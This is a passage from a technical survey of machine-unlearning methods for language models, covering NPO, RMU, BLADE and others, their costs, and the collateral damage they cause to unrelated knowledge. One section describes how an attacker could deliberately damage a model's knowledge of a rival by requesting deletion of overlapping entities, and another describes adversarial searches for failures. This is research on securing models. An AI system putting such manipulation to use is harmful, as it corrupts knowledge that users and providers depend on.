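Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget term itself. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For each answer, take the ratio r of its new probability to its old one:

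r = p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x).

With r₊ for the preferred answer and r₋ for the rejected one, DPO minimizes

−(1/β) · log σ(β·log r₊ − β·log r₋), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The constant β is positive and controls how quickly the training pressure fades once the model favours the right answer. In unlearning, the forget set supplies answers to reject but none to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the r₊ term. Since σ(−β·log r) equals 1/(1 + r^β), what remains, apart from a constant factor, is log(1 + r^β), and the NPO loss for one example is

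L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

This loss has a floor of zero, which it approaches as r approaches zero. Its gradient shows how it differs from gradient ascent. By the chain rule,

∇L = (2/β) · β·r^(β−1)·∇r / (1 + r^β).

The old probability is fixed, so ∇r = r·∇log p_θ(y|x), and therefore

∇L = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇log p_θ(y|x).

The last part is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, so NPO is gradient ascent with each example's step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to about 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely (r = 0.01), and to about 0.18 at r = 10⁻¹⁰. Because r covers the whole answer, a 20-token answer reaches r = 10⁻¹⁰ once each token's probability has dropped to about 32% of its old value. A larger β makes the factor shrink sooner (with β = 1, it is 0.02 at r = 0.01), and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches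 gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier with few and nearly unrelated examples, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Whether this holds for language models has to be tested experimentally. In their tests on TOFU's 10% split, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving model utility. It also worked for forgetting 50% and 90% of TOFU's authors when the weight of the retain term was raised to 5 and 12, respectively.

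Surprisingly, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 in their experiments improved forget quality as well as model utility. Forget quality fell only at weights above 2. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as the retrained reference would.

### SimNPO and AltPO

NPO's factor starts at 1 for every example, because every r is 1 before training begins. Fan and colleagues point out two consequences. The early steps are nearly plain gradient ascent, and the method makes no distinction at first between a fact the model knows by heart and one it barely knows. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for length instead. With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, let q = p_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|), which is the typical probability per token. The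 loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + q^β),

and the factor on the gradient-ascent step becomes

[2q^β / (1 + q^β)] · (1/|y|).

With β = 1, NPO starts with a factor of 1 for two ten-token answers whose typical per-token probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30. SimNPO starts with 0.097 for the first and 0.046 for the second, so it pushes about twice as hard on the well-known answer. It pushes less on longer answers, on the grounds that they are easier to forget. The full version of SimNPO also has a margin γ that strengthens suppression, but Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because it speeds up the loss of utility.

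The evidence for this diagnosis is uneven. When TOFU's 5% forget set was split by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter answers and 0.81 on the longer ones. Both figures pass the test comfortably, so the comparison is weak evidence. Splitting facts by how strongly the model had memorized them showed a much clearer difference, with NPO's forget quality falling to nearly zero on the strongly memorized ones. In an artificial test with a GPT-2 model trained on number sequences, NPO also harmed performance on the retain set more than SimNPO did when each had to match the retrained reference on short sequences.

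SimNPO still trains the model only on what to avoid. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) blames the lack of a positive example for the nonsense that models often produce after NPO. Its method, AltPO, puts the preferred answer back. It generates several plausible but false answers to each forget question and minimizes

average over the alternatives y_a of L_DPO(y_a, y) + w · average over the retain set of −log p_θ(y|x),

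where L_DPO is the DPO loss with y_a as the preferred answer and the true answer y as the rejected one, and w is the retain term's weight. Maini and colleagues had earlier used DPO with "I do not know the answer" as the preferred response. For the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, AltPO might instead supply romance, crime and science fiction. With a single alternative, the model would learn a new falsehood and repeat it confidently. Several alternatives spread the probability around, which is closer to how a model that had never heard of her would guess.

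### Representation misdirection

The methods so far compute their loss from the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark, works on the activations of one layer. Let h_θ(t) be the list of activations at that layer for token t, and h_0(t) the same list in the original model. Before training, RMU draws a random direction u of length one and keeps it fixed. As Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set it out, the method combines two losses:

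forget loss = average over tokens in the forget set of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens in the retain set of ‖h_θ(t) − h_0(t)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences, and c is a constant that sets how far the random target is from zero. If a layer had only two activations, (3, 4), and the target were (6, 0), the forget loss would be 9 + 16 = 25. Training would move the activations for text about the forbidden subject towards (6, 0), so later layers would receive the same meaningless pattern for any text on that subject. The retain loss would keep the activations for other text close to their original values.

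Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, RMU's forget loss has a minimum, which it reaches when the activations match the target. RMU also needs no questions and answers, so ordinary documents can serve as the forget set. However, the user must choose the layer and the constant c. A fixed c works poorly in deeper layers, so the later adaptive RMU scales it to the size of the original activations. LUNAR, another successor, replaces the random target with the activations that normally precede a refusal.

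### Self-distillation on adjusted logits

UNDIAL also gives the model a fixed target, but at the output. It uses a copy of the original model as a teacher and lowers the teacher's logit for the token to be forgotten. If z is the teacher's list of logits at some position and k is the token that came next in the forget set, the adjusted logits are

z′ = z − γ·e_k,

where e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else, and γ sets the strength. (This γ has nothing to do with SimNPO's margin.) Converting z′ to probabilities gives a target distribution p′, and the model trains to match it by minimizing

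−Σ_v p′(v) · log p_θ(v)

over the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives "historical" a probability of 0.90, "romance" 0.06 and "crime" 0.04. Subtracting γ = 5 from the first logit multiplies its unnormalized probability by e^(−5), or about 0.0067. After normalization, "historical" has 0.06, "romance" 0.57 and "crime" 0.38. The other words keep their relative odds, so the model learns to give its own next-best guesses. The loss reaches its minimum when the model matches these probabilities. Whether they resemble those of the retrained reference depends on the choice of γ.

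Many tokens in a forget set are harmless words such as "is" or "the", and suppressing them would only hurt fluency. According to Li, Geng and colleagues, the method therefore uses a grammatical parser to pick out names and other nouns, on the assumption that these carry the sensitive information. RKLD, a related method, instead fine-tunes an auxiliary model further on the forget set, identifies which logits rise, and lowers those logits in the teacher model.

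### Weight arithmetic

Another approach computes the new weights by subtraction. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, so that it knows the material even better. If the original weights are θ_0 and the copy's are θ_a, the difference τ = θ_a − θ_0 (a "task vector") records the direction in which learning moved them. The unlearned model goes the opposite way:

new θ = θ_0 − s·τ,

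where s is a chosen scale. A weight that went from 0.80 to 0.83 in the copy ends up at 0.77 if s = 1.

Subtracting τ assumes that forgetting requires the opposite weight change to further learning, which need not be true. On MUSE's news articles, Fan and colleagues found that subtracting a task vector raised the model's verbatim overlap with the forget set from 58 to 77. τ also contains any general skill the copy picked up while training on ordinary prose. Ethos tries to preserve that skill by splitting τ into components and subtracting only those it identifies with the unwanted knowledge. To save computation, other methods train and subtract an adapter instead of a full copy of the weights.

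### Updating only some of the weights

Any of the training losses above can be used to update all the weights or only some. RMU, for example, updates only the layer where it computes its loss and the two layers before it. The layer for the loss is chosen by trial and error.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one layer can suit a whole forget set. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on all of TOFU and a retrained reference fine-tuned only on the retain set. As the reference processed a forget question, they replaced the latest token's activations at one layer with those from the model fine-tuned on all of TOFU. The reference alone predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many are ordinary words that follow from the ones before. With the replaced activations, it reached 100%. Replacing activations at the last layer would succeed almost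 by definition, so it is more informative that the earliest layer at which the replacement worked varied widely from token to token.

TULIP therefore picks a layer for every token in the forget set. It converts each layer's activations directly into vocabulary scores and finds the earliest layer from which the target token stays in first place. With h for the normalized activations there and w for the list of weights that the model uses to score the target token, the forget loss is

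[(h · w) / (‖h‖·‖w‖)]²,

the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is zero at a right angle, where h contributes nothing to the token's score, and it rises again if training pushes h past that point. A retain term keeps activations on the retain set close to their old values at every layer. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP's forget quality was 0.72, against 0.04 for RMU. The advantage wasn't universal, since LUNAR scored 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16 on a smaller Llama model.

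Other methods select individual weights or neurons. DEPN gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the probability of the private information. WAGLE scores each weight by how much changing it would affect the forget loss after the other weights have readjusted to protect the retain set. For weight θ_i, where f_i and g_i are the gradients of the forget and retain losses and γ here approximates the curvature of the retain loss, its score is proportional to

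θ_i·f_i − (1/γ)·g_i·f_i.

The first product estimates the weight's importance for the forget set, and the second corrects for its overlap with the retain set.

Low-rank adapters restrict the update differently. Every layer can change, but only in ways that two thin matrices can express. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite findings that a standard LoRA adapter is too inflexible to forget selectively, which led to versions that start from matrices fitted to the forget set. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) found the restriction useful. When they trained all the weights instead of adapters on MUSE's Harry Potter task, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.66 to 0.31. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that a tight limit helps when the loss is aggressive but may keep a gentle loss from changing the model enough.

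### BLADE

BLADE brings together several of these ideas and adds an explicit stopping point for each token. At every position in the forget text it computes the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ_v p_θ(v) · log p_θ(v),

which is zero when the model is certain and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The forget loss is the average over positions of

max(0, τ·log V − H),

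where τ, a fraction that has nothing to do with task vectors, is 0.7. Once a prediction reaches 70% of the maximum entropy, its loss and gradient are exactly zero. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is as uncertain as a choice among roughly 3,800 equally likely ones.

Training alternates between repair and forgetting. BLADE takes three quick steps on the retain set and then one slower step on

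forget loss + λ·d + (ρ/2)·max(0, d)²,

where d is the amount by which the retain loss exceeds a set budget and ρ sets the size of the penalty. The weight λ adjusts itself. If the retain loss is over budget, λ rises by ρ·d, and if it is under budget, λ falls at only a tenth of that rate, so protection stays high for a long time after a violation. In tests on the Harry Potter task, a combined score for forgetting and retention dropped from 0.82 to 0.23 without the budget terms. Leaving out the repair steps barely changed it.

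Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that their method, BLADE, gets better combined scores than earlier methods on most of their tests, but the score keeps rising however much the model forgets. On TOFU's 10% split with a one-billion-weight Llama, the reference model, retrained without the forget set, gave the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.12, while BLADE lowered it to 0.01. BLADE's combined score was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the reference, which is supposed to be the ideal. BLADE sometimes answers forget questions with strings that aren't language. Its developers argue that this is safer than a plausible falsehood, which is reasonable for dangerous material, but a model that had never seen the data would not behave that way. BLADE counts as a weight-changing method only if the operator merges its adapters into the weights.

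### Training time and memory

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran eight methods on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor with 95 GB of memory. BLUR-NPO is a two-level version of NPO. PDU, like BLADE, enforces a limit on the retain loss.

| Method | TOFU 10%, 1B model: minutes | Peak memory (GB) | MUSE News, 7B model: minutes | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 18.4 | 59.4 | 79.2 |
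| Gradient difference | 2.2 | 23.6 | 102.8 | 39.5 |
| NPO | 5.9 | 29.2 | 119.3 | 79.2 |
| SimNPO | 4.1 | 24.7 | 104.8 | 79.2 |
| RMU | 1.6 | 25.4 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
| BLUR-NPO | 6.0 | 36.5 | 118.3 | 79.2 |
| PDU | 2.0 | 20.9 | 106.4 | 39.5 |
| BLADE | 12.8 | 12.2 | 133.5 | 19.3 |

BLADE takes two to twelve times as long as the others on the small model, but at most about three times as long on the larger one. It needs much less memory because it trains only the adapters. Standard training software stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight it updates, and BLADE avoids storing these for more than 99% of the weights. The other memory figures for the 7B model may be unreliable. Gradient ascent appears to need twice as much memory as gradient difference, although it does strictly less work, and four different methods have the same value, 79.2. Software settings probably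 explain part of this.

The slowest run in the table takes just over two hours, which is negligible compared with pretraining. Finding settings that work takes more time. Fan and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B, but Kim and colleagues obtained 0.04 on the same split with Llama-3.1-8B. In the BLADE comparison, which used default settings for SimNPO, the one-billion-weight model still gave the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.85 after unlearning. A method's results on one model are therefore a poor predictor of its results on another, unless someone tunes it again.

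Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, explain why this tuning is so laborious. The training loss keeps improving throughout a run, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then gets worse, so the loss doesn't show which run is best. However, they found that models from different runs lie close enough together that averages of their weights often perform better than any of them. Their cheaper procedure, EfficientSoup, trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed. It then tries mixtures of the original model and the better unlearned one,

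θ_mix = (1 − a)·θ_0 + a·θ_1,

narrowing down the fraction a by repeated halving, and afterwards mixes the winner with the second unlearned model in the same way. Testing a mixture takes seconds, because it needs only one quick score (extraction strength) and no training.

For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, seven tuning runs took 8.4 GPU-hours, while EfficientSoup took 2.5 and gave a slightly better result. Across methods and benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report that EfficientSoup reduces GPU time by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. Most of the reduction comes from training two models instead of seven, so it depends on how much tuning a developer would otherwise do, and is only about a third for someone who would have stopped after three runs.

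## How changing the weights harms unrelated abilities

A language model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights. A layer multiplies its input activations by the same weight matrix whether the text is about influenza or cricket, so a change meant to affect one subject can also alter the layer's output for others.

### Why an update spreads

Let a be the list of activations that enters a layer when the model processes a fact it should forget, and b the list for a fact it should keep. One training step on the first fact changes the layer's matrix by a multiple of u·aᵀ, where u is the direction in which the loss pushes the layer's output. For the second fact, the output shifts by the same multiple of

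(u·aᵀ)b = (a·b)·u,

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then a·b = 0.6 and a·a = 1, so the output for the kept fact moves 60% as far as the output for the forgotten one. It stays the same only if the two lists are at right angles, which makes a·b zero.

A layer with 4,096 activations has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, far fewer than the people, places and ideas a model knows about. As *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model therefore represents different things along overlapping directions, which is known as superposition, so an update aimed at one of them disturbs the others.

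A model that unlearns how to make biological weapons may also lose related knowledge, such as harmless virology, because the two subjects share vocabulary and produce similar activations. It may also lose unrelated knowledge, such as the date of a battle. General abilities, such as reasoning or writing fluently, may suffer when the update alters directions that the model uses for nearly all text.

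### How damage falls with distance

The most systematic measurements come from *PreUnlearn*, which sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. It ran gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on each of the 100 forget sets with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, producing 600 unlearned models. It then compared perplexity before and after unlearning on the forget set, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from the other clusters.

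With gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other data from the same subject and 2.42 times on data from other subjects. All three algorithms produced the same order on both models. Damage is therefore smaller on data less related to the forget set, but it still extends to other subjects.

To compare runs that forget by different amounts, the researchers define a damage ratio:

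damage ratio = ln(perplexity after / perplexity before, on text to keep) / ln(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the forget set).

The logarithms convert each rise in perplexity into extra loss per token. A damage ratio of 0 means the other text was unharmed, 1 means it was harmed as much as the forget set, and a value above 1 means it was harmed more. For the averages above, the ratio is ln 3.80 / ln 5.20 ≈ 0.81 for the same subject and ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 ≈ 0.54 for other subjects. Loss on text about unrelated subjects therefore rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set.

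Perplexity can rise without any loss of facts, for instance if the model only becomes less sure of the wording. The researchers therefore also gave the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent multiple-choice questions based on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set (from 61.4% to 52.1%), by 3.6 points on the same subject and by 2.9 points on other subjects. The last two drops are 39% and 31% of the first, so the damage looks less widespread on the quiz than it does when measured by perplexity. The forgetting also looks weaker, because the model still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly after a fivefold rise in perplexity.

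NPO and UNDIAL are gentler than gradient ascent, but not necessarily more selective. They raised perplexity on the forget set to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its old value, while gradient ascent, which had no retain term here, raised it to 12.85 times on Qwen. If NPO reached 1.65 on the forget set and had the same damage ratio for other subjects as gradient ascent, 0.54, perplexity on those subjects would rise to 1.65^0.54 ≈ 1.31 times its old value. The two methods would then be equally selective, even though perplexity on other subjects would rise by 31% with NPO, compared with 142% with gradient ascent.

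### Predicting damage before unlearning

Some forget sets caused much more damage than others under identical settings. To identify the risky ones in advance, *PreUnlearn* trained three standard statistical models to predict the damage ratio from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the forget set and the text to keep. Distance was measured with a small separate model that turns passages into lists of numbers. The distance between the centres of the two sets was the strongest single predictor, with less damage when they were further apart.

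The researchers trained these predictors on forget sets from nine clusters and tested them on the tenth. The best predictor in each case explained 71% of the variation for gradient ascent on Llama and 75% on Qwen. For NPO it explained 58% and 69%, and for UNDIAL 87% and 89%. A developer couldn't count on these figures without knowing beforehand which of the three predictors to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three predictors explained 26%, 50% and 75%.

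The reported rank correlations, which measure how well the predictions order cases by risk, are also inconsistent. For UNDIAL on Llama, one analysis gives 0.59 and another gives at least 0.86 under what should be the same test. Prediction also requires earlier unlearning runs with measured damage, because the predictors are trained on them. It is most useful to a developer who handles many requests with one model and one algorithm and wants to know which requests need the closest checks.

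### What overall scores hide

A drop in accuracy on one subject can barely change an average over many. Li, Pan and colleagues demonstrated this with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. CUT has the same retain loss, but it replaces RMU's random direction with the difference between the model's activations for prompts that call the model a novice and prompts that call it an expert. They used CUT to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU has a similarly small effect on MMLU, which fell from 58.1% to 57.1% according to the model card *Zephyr RMU*.

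Large losses in individual subjects can have little effect on the overall MMLU score. With CUT, accuracy in virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy in computer security fell from 63% to 50%. College biology hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%). If MMLU's 57 subjects were weighted equally, the virology and computer security losses would lower the overall score by only about 0.7 points. On the larger Yi-34B, accuracy in computer security fell from 84% to 46%.

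Li, Pan and colleagues also tried to remove ordinary academic subjects. When they targeted international and professional law, accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they targeted physics, accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but it had started less than ten points above guessing, so it had little room to fall.

Unlearning can damage general abilities even when much of the target knowledge remains. Li, Pan and colleagues tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set and on mismatched answers. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, but the score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades conversations from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

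### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., 2025) looks for damage that fixed benchmarks miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. The search for holes near the target used one language model to write questions around keywords from the forget set, and another to remove invalid questions and any whose answers were in the forget set. If the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a suitable question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

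The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 57.4% on MMLU, down from 58.5%. But on 105 questions about topics close to the unlearning target, its average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 45.7% of its answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant incomplete text or gibberish. For example, the model could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine.

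Ko and colleagues then searched for failures in more distant knowledge. They trained a second model by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept only those that had produced the worst answers. In the final set of 75 questions for RMU, 98.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. Because the questions were selected for causing failures, this figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. It does show that a targeted search can find dozens of varied failures in a model whose MMLU score has barely changed. The questions for RMU stayed fairly close in meaning to the first set, so they are weaker evidence of damage to distant knowledge.

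*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of knowledge holes to models that also process images. It tests these models with harmless pictures and ordinary questions, and notes that holes can come from the picture, the text, or the combination of the two.

### Benchmarks with overlapping knowledge

Older benchmarks make selective forgetting look easy because their forget and retain sets have little in common. *BLUR* (2025), which is unrelated to the BLUR-NPO algorithm, combines a question about the target with a harmless one in the same prompt. It reports that even such simple combinations cause methods that had seemed highly effective to fail. *ConceptGuard* (2026) pairs a harmful request with a harmless one about the same concept, so a model can't do well by avoiding a topic altogether. It has 2,583 pairs on 68 concepts,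 most often cybersecurity, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) and disinformation.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces WMDP++, a benchmark that adds 100 safe biology questions and 100 safe cybersecurity questions similar in subject and style to WMDP's hazardous ones. The table gives the biology results as percentages of correct answers. ELM, one of the methods in the table, trains the model to avoid words that would suggest expertise in the target subject. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step to avoid interfering with the retain set.

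| Method | Zephyr-7B: hazardous | Zephyr-7B: safe, nearby | Zephyr-7B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: hazardous | Llama-3-8B: safe, nearby | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 98 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 100 | 60.1 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 26 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 36 | 49.0 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 28 | 52.8 | 33.2 | 48 | 53.9 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 36 | 52.7 | 27.4 | 38 | 53.8 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 47 | 57.6 | 25.0 | 26 | 40.2 |
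| SimNPO | 45.6 | 67 | 47.4 | 26.1 | 29 | 37.1 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the safe questions. Even on MMLU's biology questions, the score fell only from 72.0% to 69.2%.

GPT-5.2 wrote the benchmark's questions, and no human expert checked the ones on biology. The original Zephyr got 98% of them right, which is surprisingly high for a small model on supposedly doctoral-level questions, so they may contain clues to the answers. With only 100 questions, a score of 47% also has a margin of error of about ten points. These weaknesses could not explain a fall of 51 points, but the fall may partly reflect trouble with the test format. When Diamant and colleagues put other safe questions and their answers in the prompt, the ELM version of Zephyr rose from 28% to 93%, so most of its knowledge was evidently still there. With the same prompt, the versions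 made with the other methods fell to 25%, the score of a model that always picks the same letter on a balanced test.

### Selective forgetting or less forgetting

In Diamant and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, the more hazardous knowledge a method removed, the more safe knowledge it destroyed. This held across all five methods, and on Llama only NPO and OrthoGrad broke the pattern. SimNPO preserved the most safe biology knowledge on Zephyr, but it also left the hazardous score at 45.6%. Counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing, SimNPO kept about 50% of the model's hazardous score and 58% of its safe score. RMU kept 16% and 30%, and ELM kept about 4% of each.

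Ko and colleagues provide some evidence that methods differ in how much harm they do. They trained models with three unlearning methods on a set of harmful requests until a separate classifier found no harmful answers. On nearby harmless questions that the original model had answered well, the share of answers that got the lowest grade was 75.2% with gradient ascent and a KL retain term, 38.5% with LLMU, and 31.7% with NPO and a retain term. Weaker forgetting therefore doesn't fully explain NPO's advantage over gradient ascent, although models that pass the same classifier may still have forgotten to different depths. The two methods also used different retain terms, which may account for some of the gap.

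### Entities nobody asked to remove

So far, the damage has mostly affected subjects related to the unlearned material. Li, Zhu and colleagues looked for connections that a reader of the unlearning request wouldn't notice. They collected 100,000 entities, such as people and places, from Wikidata and compared the representations of their names within Llama-3.1-8B and within Qwen2.5-7B, after correcting for directions that all the names share. They counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine similarity between their activations was at least 0.9 in at least one layer. They then chose target entities from sets of general facts, medical terms and social groups, and unlearned other entities that overlapped with these targets.

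Another language model graded answers about each entity from 0 to 1. The average grade fell by 0.331 for the targets, which no unlearning request had named, and by 0.082 for unrelated entities. When Li, Zhu and colleagues instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, the targets' average grade fell by only 0.052. In the worst case, gradient ascent on Llama lowered the targets' grade from 0.850 to 0.281, while the grade for the entities it was meant to remove fell less, from 0.787 to 0.382.

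Some of the damage would be hard to spot. One damaged model repeated the same word over and over when asked about Nintendo, but others fluently described the wrong thing, such as a thriller film when asked about women. Checking whether the requested entities are gone would not reveal this. Li, Zhu and colleagues therefore treat it as a security problem. An attacker could harm a model's knowledge of a rival company by asking the provider to delete apparently unrelated entities. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. On Qwen, choosing the entities with a smaller model from the same family still lowered the targets' grades by 0.090 to 0.168.

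The cause of the damage is less certain than the damage itself. The comparison used equal numbers of random and chosen requests, but the model did not forget both sets equally thoroughly, which may exaggerate the contrast. The names in the overlapping pairs shared few letters but were moderately similar in meaning (0.66 on a scale up to 1), so calling them "unrelated" is a little strong. The overlap was also much weaker when the names appeared in questions. In a sample of social groups, the average cosine similarity in questions was 0.26, compared with 0.13 for pairs with unrelated entities.

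### Repeated updates

Each further update to the weights can add to the damage. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama on social groups, varying the number of passes over the same requests from one to eight. With gradient ascent, the loss for the requested entities grew from 0.033 to 0.800, and the loss for the overlapping targets grew from 0.066 to 0.855. NPO gave almost the same results. The loss for entities with no special overlap was at most 0.135. No number of passes removed the requested entities and spared the overlapping targets, so a provider can't solve the problem by stopping earlier or later.

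Real providers would also face separate unlearning requests over time, not just repeated passes over one request. "MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models" tests successive requests and concludes that existing methods could not sustain them. If each request raised perplexity on unrelated text by 5% and the effects multiplied, perplexity would reach 2.65 times its original value after 20 requests. The increase could be smaller if the requests damage the same knowledge, or larger if each one makes the model easier to damage. A developer can avoid stacking updates by restarting from the original weights for each new request and unlearning all the requests so far together, but the forget set then keeps growing.

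### Retain data

The most common remedy, a retain set, works best for the material it contains. Ko and colleagues used the TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions, as the retain set for the unlearning method LLMU. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 0.560 to 0.607, while its MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.1. A benchmark that overlaps with the retain set can therefore make a damaged model look improved.

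Li, Pan and colleagues prepared retain sets on general biology and computing to include material close to the target, but CUT worked better with ordinary Wikipedia text because training on the related material retaught the model some of the hazardous knowledge. The retain set is therefore least useful for protecting knowledge close to the target, where unlearning does the most damage.

Ko and colleagues trained an LLMU model on the questions it had failed. When they used a KL term, none of the nearby questions got the lowest grade any more, but 90% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful again. Ordinary training on the same questions brought back only 10% of the harmful answers, but the model could still develop new failures.

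Ko and colleagues also returned to the original model and repeated the unlearning with the known holes in the retain set. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after the first round, rose to 65.2% after the second, and fell to 27.6% after the third. In every round, a new search for distant holes found questions on which 87% to 95% of the answers failed. They compare this to peeling an onion, because they found new holes after each repair.

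### Orthogonal updates

Another remedy follows from the calculation at the start of this section: make each update at right angles to whatever should stay. OrthoGrad does this with gradients. If f is the gradient of the forget loss and g that of the retain loss, the simplest version of the idea replaces f with

f − [(f·g) / (g·g)]·g.

The resulting update is at right angles to g, so a very small step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged. Real steps are larger and can change the retain loss, and g reflects only the retain examples the developer supplied. Those examples didn't cover the safe questions in the WMDP++ biology test, and OrthoGrad's scores on those questions fell to 36% and 38%.

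Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, protects neighbouring knowledge explicitly. The method (OBU) first runs harmless requests from ConceptGuard through the model and finds the main directions of their activations in a layer. If the columns of V are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the matrix

P = I − V·Vᵀ

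removes them from any activations h, where I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged. OBU trains an adapter by gradient ascent on hacking texts, but feeds it P·h instead of h. If V contains the single direction (1, 0), for example, and h is (3, 1), the adapter receives (0, 1). Activations that lie entirely along the protected directions become zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output for them.

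The protected directions must be few enough to leave room for forgetting. In the layers Ronchetti changed, an average of 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the harmless activations' squared size. Unlearning can still alter the remaining 5%, along with harmless knowledge that the sample requests don't represent.

The results are hard to interpret as selective forgetting. On Qwen3.5-4B, OBU reduced compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still complied with every harmless one. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. As Ronchetti acknowledges, unlearning mostly made the model refuse more often, and a model that had almost never refused before unlearning did not start refusing. On Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Protecting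 more directions raised MMLU accuracy to 43.3%, but it also raised accuracy on hazardous questions to 33.3%.

The measure of harmless ability is also flawed because it only records whether the model complies, so a confidently wrong answer counts as a success. An adapter trained on Qwen without the constraint also lost nothing on this measure, so the perfect score can't be credited to the orthogonal update.

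### Localization and repair

Changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily prevent harm to unrelated abilities. CUT and RMU update only three layers, yet CUT still caused performance in virology to collapse, and RMU still damaged performance in nearby areas of biology. Changing a few layers can do a lot of harm because text on every subject passes through them. OBU, whose results are described above, changed only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers. Ko and colleagues used low-rank adapters for LLMU, gradient ascent and NPO, and found knowledge holes with all of them. Localization may still help when it finds weights that matter much more to the target than to anything else, but limiting the number of weights doesn't ensure that the chosen weights meet this condition.

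Repairing the model after unlearning has a clearer benefit, but it can undo part of the deletion. Li, Zhu and colleagues first identify which protected entities overlap with a deletion request. After unlearning, they train the model to restore those entities while still suppressing the entities to be forgotten, and they remove any part of the restoring gradient that would revive the latter. Across six tests on Llama, this raised the average grade for the damaged protected entities from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. It also raised the grade for the entities to be forgotten from 0.40 to 0.56, compared with 0.81 before unlearning, which may be unacceptable if the request was made on legal grounds.

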